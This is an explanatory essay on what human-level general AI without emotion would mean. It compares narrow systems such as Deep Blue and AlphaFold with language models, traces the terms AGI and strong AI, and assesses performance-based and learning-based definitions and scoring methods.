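# Human-level general AI without emotion: what it would mean, how it differs from narrow AI, and whether it is feasible

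## Narrow AI, general AI and the older terms "hard" and "strong" AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, from reading a lease to learning a new card game, though exact definitions differ. Narrow AI, its opposite, is competent only at the task or small set of tasks it was built or trained for. "Hard AI" is a popular name for human-level AGI, and people who use the phrase often picture a machine that can do whatever a capable person can do but feels nothing.

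Whether anyone could build that machine depends a good deal on which features it must have. The vocabulary makes this harder to see because "strong", "hard" and "general" came from different people in different debates, and later writers used the terms interchangeably.

### What makes a system narrow

*Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, distinguishes narrow from general AI by whether a system can transfer what it has learned to other tasks. A narrow system may do well at translation or a game but cannot apply what it has learned anywhere else. This is usually because, before the system ran, engineers fixed the form of its inputs and outputs, chose a single objective and, if it learned from data, gave it only one kind. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and AlphaFold are the standard examples, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*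 lists all three among the systems that arguably beat every human at one thing without being general.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters, and picked the move that led to the best score. "All it does is figure out a good move from a chess position," wrote Ford and Hayes (1997) in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, and they put it in the same category as a pocket calculator. They did not mean this as an insult, since nobody complains that a cheese grater makes bad omelettes. But Deep Blue would have needed new code and new hardware to play even draughts, a simpler game, because its special chips generated only chess moves. It also could not teach a beginner or explain in words why it had given up a pawn.

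AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, looks broader at first. Its makers gave it the rules of a game but no human games to copy. A neural network (a program with many numbers that training adjusts) took in the board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used both to choose moves. The program played itself millions of times, and training adjusted the network to better match the results of the search and of the games. The same method surpassed the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

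So the training method had some breadth, but the players it produced had almost none. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the chess network could not even take a Go board as input because the board is a different size. The method also needed an exact simulator of the game and a clear winner at the end. Most work has neither. Nobody can replay a rent negotiation a million times, and it may take years for people to agree on who got the better deal.

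AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The second version, from 2020, takes the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from databases, and outputs coordinates for the atoms with a confidence estimate. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over about fifty years. IBM's overview rates it above all human scientists at this prediction, which is a fair but limited comparison, because scientists mostly found structures by experiment and rarely tried to predict them from the sequence. AlphaFold cannot design the experiment that would check its answer, or judge whether the protein is worth a drug company's investment. A later version also accepts DNA and small molecules, but it still only predicts molecular shape.

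### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and slightly adjusts the network's billions of parameters to make that token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, the network can continue almost any document, but it may respond to a question with more questions. To correct this, developers train it on examples of good answers. They then have it make many attempts at a task, score each attempt, and train it to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The scores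 may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A model on its own takes in text, and nowadays often images, and puts out more text. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. To make one, developers add a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model puts out a request in an agreed format, for instance to search the web or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or money. Saving notes in files lets the agent continue tasks that involve more text than the model can take in at once. A better harness can therefore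 make the same model seem more intelligent, which makes intelligence harder to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), still recommends testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. The paper acknowledges that this is odd, and compares it to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator.

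A basic language model seems to share the engineering decisions that made Deep Blue narrow. It has one form of input and output, it is first trained on one objective, and all its data are text. Yet it can translate, write programs and discuss a rash. Text is a very unusual kind of data because people can express nearly any task in it. Narrowness depends on what the finished system can do, so those decisions explain how many systems became narrow but don't define the term.

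### From Turing's game to "AGI"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and described a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes.

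The imitation game can cover a broad range of subjects because the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, and he remarked that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. But the game tests resemblance to a person, which is slightly different from ability. In the sample sum, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets 105,621, when the right answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but it fits his later remark in the paper that a machine playing the game would have to make deliberate mistakes or its arithmetic would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. Such a machine could fail the test. Turing replied that if a machine did pass, nobody would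 need to worry about this objection.

Turing explained why his readers would find all this hard to believe. Every machine they had seen was "designed for a very limited purpose" and useless for even a slightly different one, so they assumed that all machines must be narrow. He countered that digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed can do the work of any other if somebody gives it the right program. This is a fact about hardware, and it is easy to read too much into it. A laptop is universal in Turing's sense, but it cannot translate Portuguese until somebody has produced a program that does.

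Turing also addressed whether a machine must feel in order to think. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes at length, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson had refused to accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same would be true of other people, whom we politely assume to think.

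Thirty years later, the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" into the dispute, and they have caused most of the confusion since. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols.

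Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI concerns whether running a program can amount to having a mind, not how many things the program can do. Strong AI in his sense was a claim about even the narrow program he chose to attack, which came from Roger Schank's group at Yale and answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Told that a man's hamburger arrived burned to a crisp and that he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story never says whether he did. A chess program that understood chess just by running would prove strong AI right, while an AGI with no mind would not support it. People who use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, which is now common, are using the term in a different sense from Searle's.

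The term AGI first appeared in an argument about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence could not restrain. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that people can use in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues, who credit him with the first use of the term, quote the definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition sound milder and obscures its purpose, since Gubrud was asking whether a machine could replace human brains in running a mine or planning a battle. He wrote that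 for this purpose it need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that the job doesn't require. The earliest known definition of AGI therefore did not depend on whether the machine had an inner life. Gubrud also doubted that such a machine would stay at the human level for long. It would not tire, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling, so a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed it.

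Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities. They had been calling it "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better name. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. The DeepMind paper, which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005.

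Goertzel passed over "strong AI" for two reasons, although the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using the phrase for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Its antonym would have labelled Deep Blue, a rather strong chess player, as weak, and Searle had already given the phrase a technical meaning. Goertzel summarises that meaning as the idea that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle's claim was instead that running the right program is enough for having a mind, and behaviour is only what leads people to believe it. The paraphrase shows how quickly the meaning drifts, even among people trying to be careful. The book's account of AGI, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, also differs from Gubrud's in that it includes some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made.

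### What people have meant by "hard AI"

Journalists and lecturers have used "hard AI" more loosely than any of these terms. An undated Business Insider article, *Here's when artificial intelligence could go from helpful to scary*, first says that hard AI is meant to mimic the human mind and soft AI is not. A few lines later it switches without explanation to "strong AI", which the MIT lecturer Irving Wladawsky-Berger defines as a machine that can match or exceed human intelligence in reasoning, planning and conversation on any subject. By the end the article is discussing people who expect machines to become sentient, and a reader could mistake these three ideas for one.

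A program can match human performance or mimic how people think without doing both. Deep Blue matched the best human chess player without mimicking him much, since it relied on far more search than a person could manage. A program could also mimic people closely, forgetting what they forget and getting distracted when they do, and be useful only for psychology.

At least one university teaches the first meaning as the standard one. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Hard AI vs. Soft AI* define hard AI as doing things the way people do and soft AI as doing anything that works. A companion set, *Soft AI vs. Hard AI*, gives Google search as an example of a soft system and ACT-R, a program that psychologists structured after theories of human thought, as a hard one. The lecturer bets that the human model is the best route to "a real AI" and that the big-data approach probably won't get there,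 but acknowledges the drawback that we don't know how people do it. By this definition, a language model that learned from trillions of tokens is soft AI, and it would still be soft if it reached human level across the board and so counted as an AGI.

Other sources use the words roughly as Searle did. In a letter to the computing magazine ACM Queue, a reader complains that people who advertise "soft AI" really mean weak AI and only want a word they can trademark. According to an article at Mediamatic, critics of "Hard ai" accept that an artificial mind is possible if it has all the causal powers relevant to conscious intelligence, and "causal powers" is Searle's expression. Somebody who asks whether hard AI is possible may therefore be asking whether a machine can copy human thinking, match human ability, or have a conscious mind. Evidence that settles one of these questions could easily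 leave the others open.

### Breadth, level and feeling

Even without the imitation of human methods, the popular phrase conflates three properties. Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do. Level is how well it does them, which means little without specific tasks and people to compare it with. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at the level of a world champion but could do nothing else. Feeling is whether the system consciously experiences emotions. Goertzel distinguishes the first two as the generality of an intelligence and its degree. He adds that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

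Level, breadth and feeling can each occur without the other two. Deep Blue and AlphaZero have level alone. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of breadth alone. After seeing a few examples, it would attempt translation, trivia, verse or arithmetic, but it did many of these badly. In OpenAI's own tests, it got roughly one in ten five-digit additions right. Few people thought it felt anything. No machine is an agreed example of feeling alone, but a newborn baby comes close, because it can be in distress and can do almost none of the tasks used to compare machines with adults.

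Ford and Hayes imagined a dog that was the second-best chess player in the world. Everyone would call it a very smart dog, they wrote, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. The dog would have a high level in one game, almost no breadth in human tasks and, on most people's view of dogs, feelings. "Hard AI without emotion" describes a machine with human breadth and human level but no feelings. Breadth, level and feeling may seem to belong together because the familiar example of breadth and level, a human adult, also has feelings. The examples above show only that the three words mean different things. Apart from the human adult, none of them reaches human breadth and level, so they can't show that a system could do so and still feel nothing.

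### A thousand programs behind one switchboard

Breadth is the hardest of the three to define, and a thought experiment shows why. Suppose a company collects a thousand narrow programs, each better than any human expert at its own task, such as playing chess, predicting protein shapes, translating, reading invoices or planning delivery routes. A simple switchboard program reads each request and passes it to the right specialist. A customer who only asked for those thousand tasks would find the service very impressive and might well call it general.

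Then somebody sends in a board game that her nephew has just invented, with the rules written in Portuguese, and asks for a decent opening move. The translation program can put the rules into English. The game-playing program could perhaps master the game in an afternoon, but only if it had an exact simulator. If none of the thousand programs can turn written rules into a simulator, the request fails, because the switchboard can only choose among the programs it has. A person with no special gift for games would read the translated rules, ask what happens when two pieces land on the same square, and be playing by the evening, though badly.

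The collection can't acquire a skill that nobody installed. Nothing carries over from one specialist to the next, so the other programs can't use whatever the chess program has learned about sacrificing material for position. The programs also don't work together unless somebody has made them compatible. The Middlesex notes call soft AI brittle for this reason, and give the example of robots whose vision system doesn't communicate with the motor system. The company can repair any particular gap by having its engineers write program number 1,001, which the computers will run because they are universal in Turing's sense, but then it is the engineers who have the ability to deal with something new.

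Eric Drexler, whose writings on molecular manufacturing had helped to set off Gubrud's worries in 1997, drew the opposite conclusion from this last point. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that a collection of services could do everything people expect from an AGI, an idea he called comprehensive AI services. Developing a new AI program is itself a set of tasks, such as specifying the problem, gathering data, choosing a design, training it and testing the result. AI services can take over those tasks one at a time. Once they have, the collection can make new services, so when the nephew's game arrives it can build what it lacks. Drexler thought this was a likelier path than a single all-purpose agent, and a safer one, because each service would do a bounded job with bounded resources and no single system would need long-range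 goals of its own.

Drexler's argument is a good answer to the complaint that a collection of narrow programs can't grow, but how well it answers the other objections depends on details. Building a new service takes time and data, while a person can often deal with something new in the middle of a conversation. Some jobs are also hard to divide into services because much of the work is finding out what the tasks are. A manager trying to fix a failing school spends most of the day doing this. A defender of Drexler could say that these are also services, just harder ones to build. That may be true, but a service that can take a vague request about something unfamiliar, work out what would count as success and arrange for the missing skill starts to look like a fairly general system. Drexler and people who expect one broad agent to prevail disagree about whether that job can also be split among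 narrow programs.

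## Definitions based on performance at human tasks

Most people who define AGI choose a set of tasks and a group of people, and call a system an AGI if it does the tasks as well as those people do, regardless of how it works. A system that routes each task to one of a thousand separate programs could qualify, just as a single model could. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on which tasks and which people are chosen, and the best-known definitions differ on both.

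### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are roughly anything somebody would pay for, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best in each trade. "Most" is also unclear, since it could refer to hours, occupations or wages, and a system could cover most of one but not most of another. A machine that could do every office job might cover most of the wages in a rich city but still miss most of the hours worked in the world, because people spend so many hours growing food, driving, cleaning and looking after each other.

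It is uncertain whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, guessed that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They also objected that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. And they thought that a standard based on economic value would require somebody to deploy the system, which the law or public opinion might prevent. This last objection seems weaker against the charter's actual wording, because a system could outperform solicitors at drafting wills in a trial without being deployed.

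The charter requires autonomy, which similar definitions tend to omit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of several families of AGI definitions, rates performance-based definitions poorly on this point. If a definition doesn't mention autonomy, readers can't tell whether good work still counts when the system needed a person's guidance to produce it. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" at least excludes a system that needs constant human help.

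OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* drops the reference to work and instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI than the charter had.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid of performance and generality instead of a single threshold. A system's performance is Emerging if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, Competent from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert from the 90th, Virtuoso from the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everybody. Systems are also classed as either narrow, if they handle a clearly limited set of tasks, or general, if they handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing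 when to ask for help.

On this grid, Deep Blue is Virtuoso Narrow AI, AlphaFold is Superhuman Narrow AI, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was Emerging AGI. When Morris and colleagues wrote, no system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought best matched what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. Their definition doesn't require a system to do physical work, though they would count that ability as extra generality. It also doesn't require consciousness or human-like thinking, because they think a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it.

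The word "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of people who can read and write. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI for median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI, but the two standards are very different. Most adults can't program, so the median adult would score nothing on a programming test and a very poor system could do better. The median among programmers is a much higher bar.

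No human performs most tasks as well as the median skilled person. That would require the skills of an ordinary tax lawyer, an ordinary radiologist and an ordinary Portuguese translator, among many others. Competent AGI therefore means a system with a far wider range than any human, even if it is only average among skilled people at each task. This may well be the right target for somebody worried about jobs, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it.

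Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI, so they seem to take "outperform humans" to mean beating about 99 in 100 skilled workers. An employer would probably accept a lower standard. Their grid also has no levels of generality between a single game and nearly everything, and they accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) fills part of the gap with levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to work successfully across most domains of human cognitive tasks.

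### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult. They wanted a numerical measure of this, and based the tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The classification has broad abilities, such as memory, and narrower ones within them, such as remembering the gist of a story. Evaluators test a system on each, using versions of the tests psychologists give people.

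Ten domains carry 10 per cent each, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
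| Working memory | holding information in mind while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
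| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each figure is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player must infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 overall, and 10 of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The table illustrates the method better than it describes current systems, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models on their project page.

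The definition leaves out movement and touch. It also leaves out the specialist know-how that makes people employable, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure human-level AI, not what they call "economy-level" AI. They count only the knowledge and skills that well-educated individuals commonly have, so an AI does not need the combined expertise of a lawyer, a radiologist and a translator to meet the definition.

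The 57 per cent is a share of the available marks, not a percentile or 57 per cent of a person. Full marks represent someone highly proficient in every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a degree. Many graduates would probably lose marks on mentally folding paper shapes or spotting the odd note in a tune.

### A profile instead of a total

In DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The adults would get the same instructions as the AI system and access to the same tools. Evaluators would then work out, for each of ten faculties, what percentage of the sample the system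 outperforms.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. The list leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the total score used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues note that speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, rather than what it can do. The list covers physical work only partly. Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, but touch and smell get no detailed treatment.

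The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary profiles and does not include any of real systems. Good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition are scarce. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing such tests.

One example profile is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would match it. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share must be higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it would still be well below half. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

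None of the four definitions requires a machine to feel anything, and Morris and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness and sentience from the requirements. But some of the tasks involve emotion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a system to recognise emotions in faces, and Burnell and colleagues include expressing emotion through tone of voice. A machine without feelings could in principle get full marks, but it would need to be able to read other people's feelings.

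### When one score is zero

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage reduces its overall result from 57 per cent to 0. GPT-4 also gets 0, so the two models tie, although GPT-5 is plainly better. A small change in one score can also change the result a great deal. If GPT-5 had scored one out of ten for storage, its geometric mean would have been about 49 per cent.

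Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something in between. He used the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to s₁₀,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where the exponent p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Lower values bring the result closer and closer to the single worst score. Fourati averaged M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 got 24 per cent and GPT-4 got 7.

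Two of his other figures seem inconsistent with the original ones. Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58, not 57, and its geometric mean as 16, not 0. He gets 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, so the result reveals very little about GPT-5. Making that number a thousand times smaller would have halved the 16. The headline figure depends much less on this choice, since an exact zero would only lower it to about 22.

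Fourati's main argument for penalising imbalance is that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for example, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. He also points out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This comparison is weak support because the puzzles' designers could have raised those scores by including easier puzzles, so the scores are not on the same scale as the 24 and 58 per cent.

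The dependence argument is better, but it doesn't apply equally to every domain. Someone born deaf who signs instead of speaking could score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then absurdly put her general intelligence at zero. Applying the geometric mean to finer divisions makes the problem worse. When Fourati used it within the domains, GPT-5's hearing score fell from about 60 per cent to almost nothing, because the model scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the separate sounds in words. A tone-deaf person's hearing score could fall in the same way.

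The importance of a missing ability seems to depend on whether something else can do its job. Sign language does for a deaf person nearly everything that speech does for others. Long-term memory has weaker substitutes. Developers often give a model a very long text to work from, which amounts to using working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. One can test whether they are right about a particular job by giving that job to a system. No averaging method will settle the question, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

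### Amnesia and a colleague's name

If an illness left a retired history teacher unable to retain a new fact for more than a few minutes, she could still explain the Congress of Vienna, do her accounts and win at chess. She could get at most 90 per cent on the Hendrycks score, so she would not match the well-educated adult in the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example to warn that an AI with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". On Fourati's measure, she would score about 36 per cent even if her other nine scores were perfect.

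She would also struggle to meet OpenAI's definition, because few employers could use somebody who forgets every instruction within hours. It is less clear whether she would meet the requirement in *Levels of AGI* to learn new skills. Burnell and colleagues note that people's ability to learn skills can differ from their ability to learn facts, so she might get better at a new game without remembering that she had played it. In their framework, her profile would show a much lower score for memory than for her other abilities.

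Yet hardly anyone would say that her intelligence had become narrow, or put her in a category with Deep Blue. These definitions require matching a capable adult, and a person can fail to do that without being a specialist. The same must be true of machines, so a system that scores zero for storage isn't necessarily narrow AI, even if it isn't an AGI.

A system that did most paid office work to a good professional standard but couldn't learn a new colleague's name would still be an AGI under OpenAI's definition, if office work made up most valuable work and the system needed little supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes quite a good case for accepting this result. It argues that when a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid mental labour, insisting on some further ingredient of generality can look like putting metaphysics ahead of a practical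 fact.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not call the system an AGI. One of their sample questions for long-term storage is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" Their rule is awkward, though, because a system that couldn't retain names but could retain everything else would lose a few marks at most and still fall short of the strict standard of 100 per cent. Morris and colleagues would have to decide whether the failure was isolated or a sign that the system couldn't learn new skills, such as following a revised expenses procedure.

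Suppose, though, that the harness saves a note reading "Priya, accounts, started Monday" and shows it to the model each morning. Burnell and colleagues test how well the whole system keeps track of information, however it does so, and by that standard it now remembers Priya. Hendrycks and colleagues are more inclined to see the note as a contortion that hides a missing ability. If the note counts as the machine's memory, it seems fair to let the history teacher keep a notebook. The teacher and the machine would then both greet Priya by name, and both would do badly when nobody had realised that something was worth writing down.

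The phrase "most paid office work" is also suspect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that results on a set of tasks are only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses it. A company selling this system would naturally pick jobs that fit into one sitting, such as reviewing a contract, and leave out guiding a difficult client through an eight-month dispute. It could also add or drop tasks after seeing the results. Even if the results were accurate, the company would have both chosen the test and declared that its system had passed. The forgotten name would be a more serious failure under definitions that focus on learning, such as those of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter or of François Chollet.

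### Whether "human-level" names a standard

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything because it gives no definite standard to compare a system with. People's abilities vary enormously with their upbringing, education, culture and tools. There is also no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities into one result, and no fixed limit on the time or resources that the person or machine may use.

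Specifying the sample answers most of this criticism. Suppose somebody tests 2,000 Norwegian adults with an upper secondary education on a published list of task types, allows them a calculator and an hour, and reports that a system beat 60 per cent of them at reasoning. That claim is definite, and another laboratory could check it. A sample from Nigeria, or from Norway in 1950, would give a different baseline, so the standard is local, like the pass mark for a driving test. Majumdar holds that any claim of AGI must specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Naming the sample, tasks and tools comes close to meeting that demand. He objects mainly to the bare phrase, and his criticism is fair when someone uses it without saying which people and which tasks they mean.

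He also objects that people are not general in any formal sense, which he thinks would be a problem even with a fixed baseline. Our abilities fit the surroundings we live in. We fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine, and we pick up hints in conversation because we grew up among people who drop them. Matching us would show that a system shares our particular range of abilities, not that it can solve problems in general. This seems correct, and it is a good reason not to expect a human-level system to be competent at everything. It might not be able to do AlphaFold's task, for instance, which lies mostly outside the human range. But running a school or settling an insurance claim requires exactly the human range of abilities, so "human-level" is the right comparison for someone who wants a machine to do such work, even if it doesn't formally define generality.

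Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. A system that clears the pass mark comfortably would keep that status after a small change in weights, since shifting one per cent of the weight from some tasks to others can alter its success rate by at most one percentage point. Small changes to the tasks themselves are more troubling, because a system may do well on a familiar question and fail a reworded version. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions for this reason, since companies sometimes train their models on material very close to the tests. Burnell and colleagues would go further by keeping the questions private and having an independent party audit the tasks and results.

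## Definitions based on learning and adaptation

A company that knows which tasks are on a test can prepare its system for them, so a high score may reflect the preparation more than the system. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining intelligence as the ability to cope with what one was not prepared for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the disagreement over how to define intelligence to two founders of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines do things that people need intelligence to do. John McCarthy's view was closer to making machines do tasks that nobody had prepared them for.

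In people, skill is usually good evidence of the ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a chess program, because its engineers may have done all the learning.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

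In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and an agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it can do well only by learning them or by being lucky.

An agent's score in one environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, and Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which this total can't exceed 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

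Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but answering 58 would not seem clever. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for making the simple guess.

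Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets slightly more, 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525. A specialist that scores 1 in only the most complex environment gets 0.125.

Deep Blue is more like that second specialist. A program describing chess is much longer than three bits, so chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time.

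The same weighting is a problem for measuring human-level AI. Nearly all jobs, such as running a school, are far more complicated than chess, so performance in them would barely affect the total score. Legg and Hutter concede that humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems reasonable. Preferring simple explanations is good advice for an agent that doesn't know what environment it is in, but that doesn't justify giving most of the weight to environments simpler than noughts and crosses when testing an agent that will work in a hospital.

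### Why nobody can compute the score

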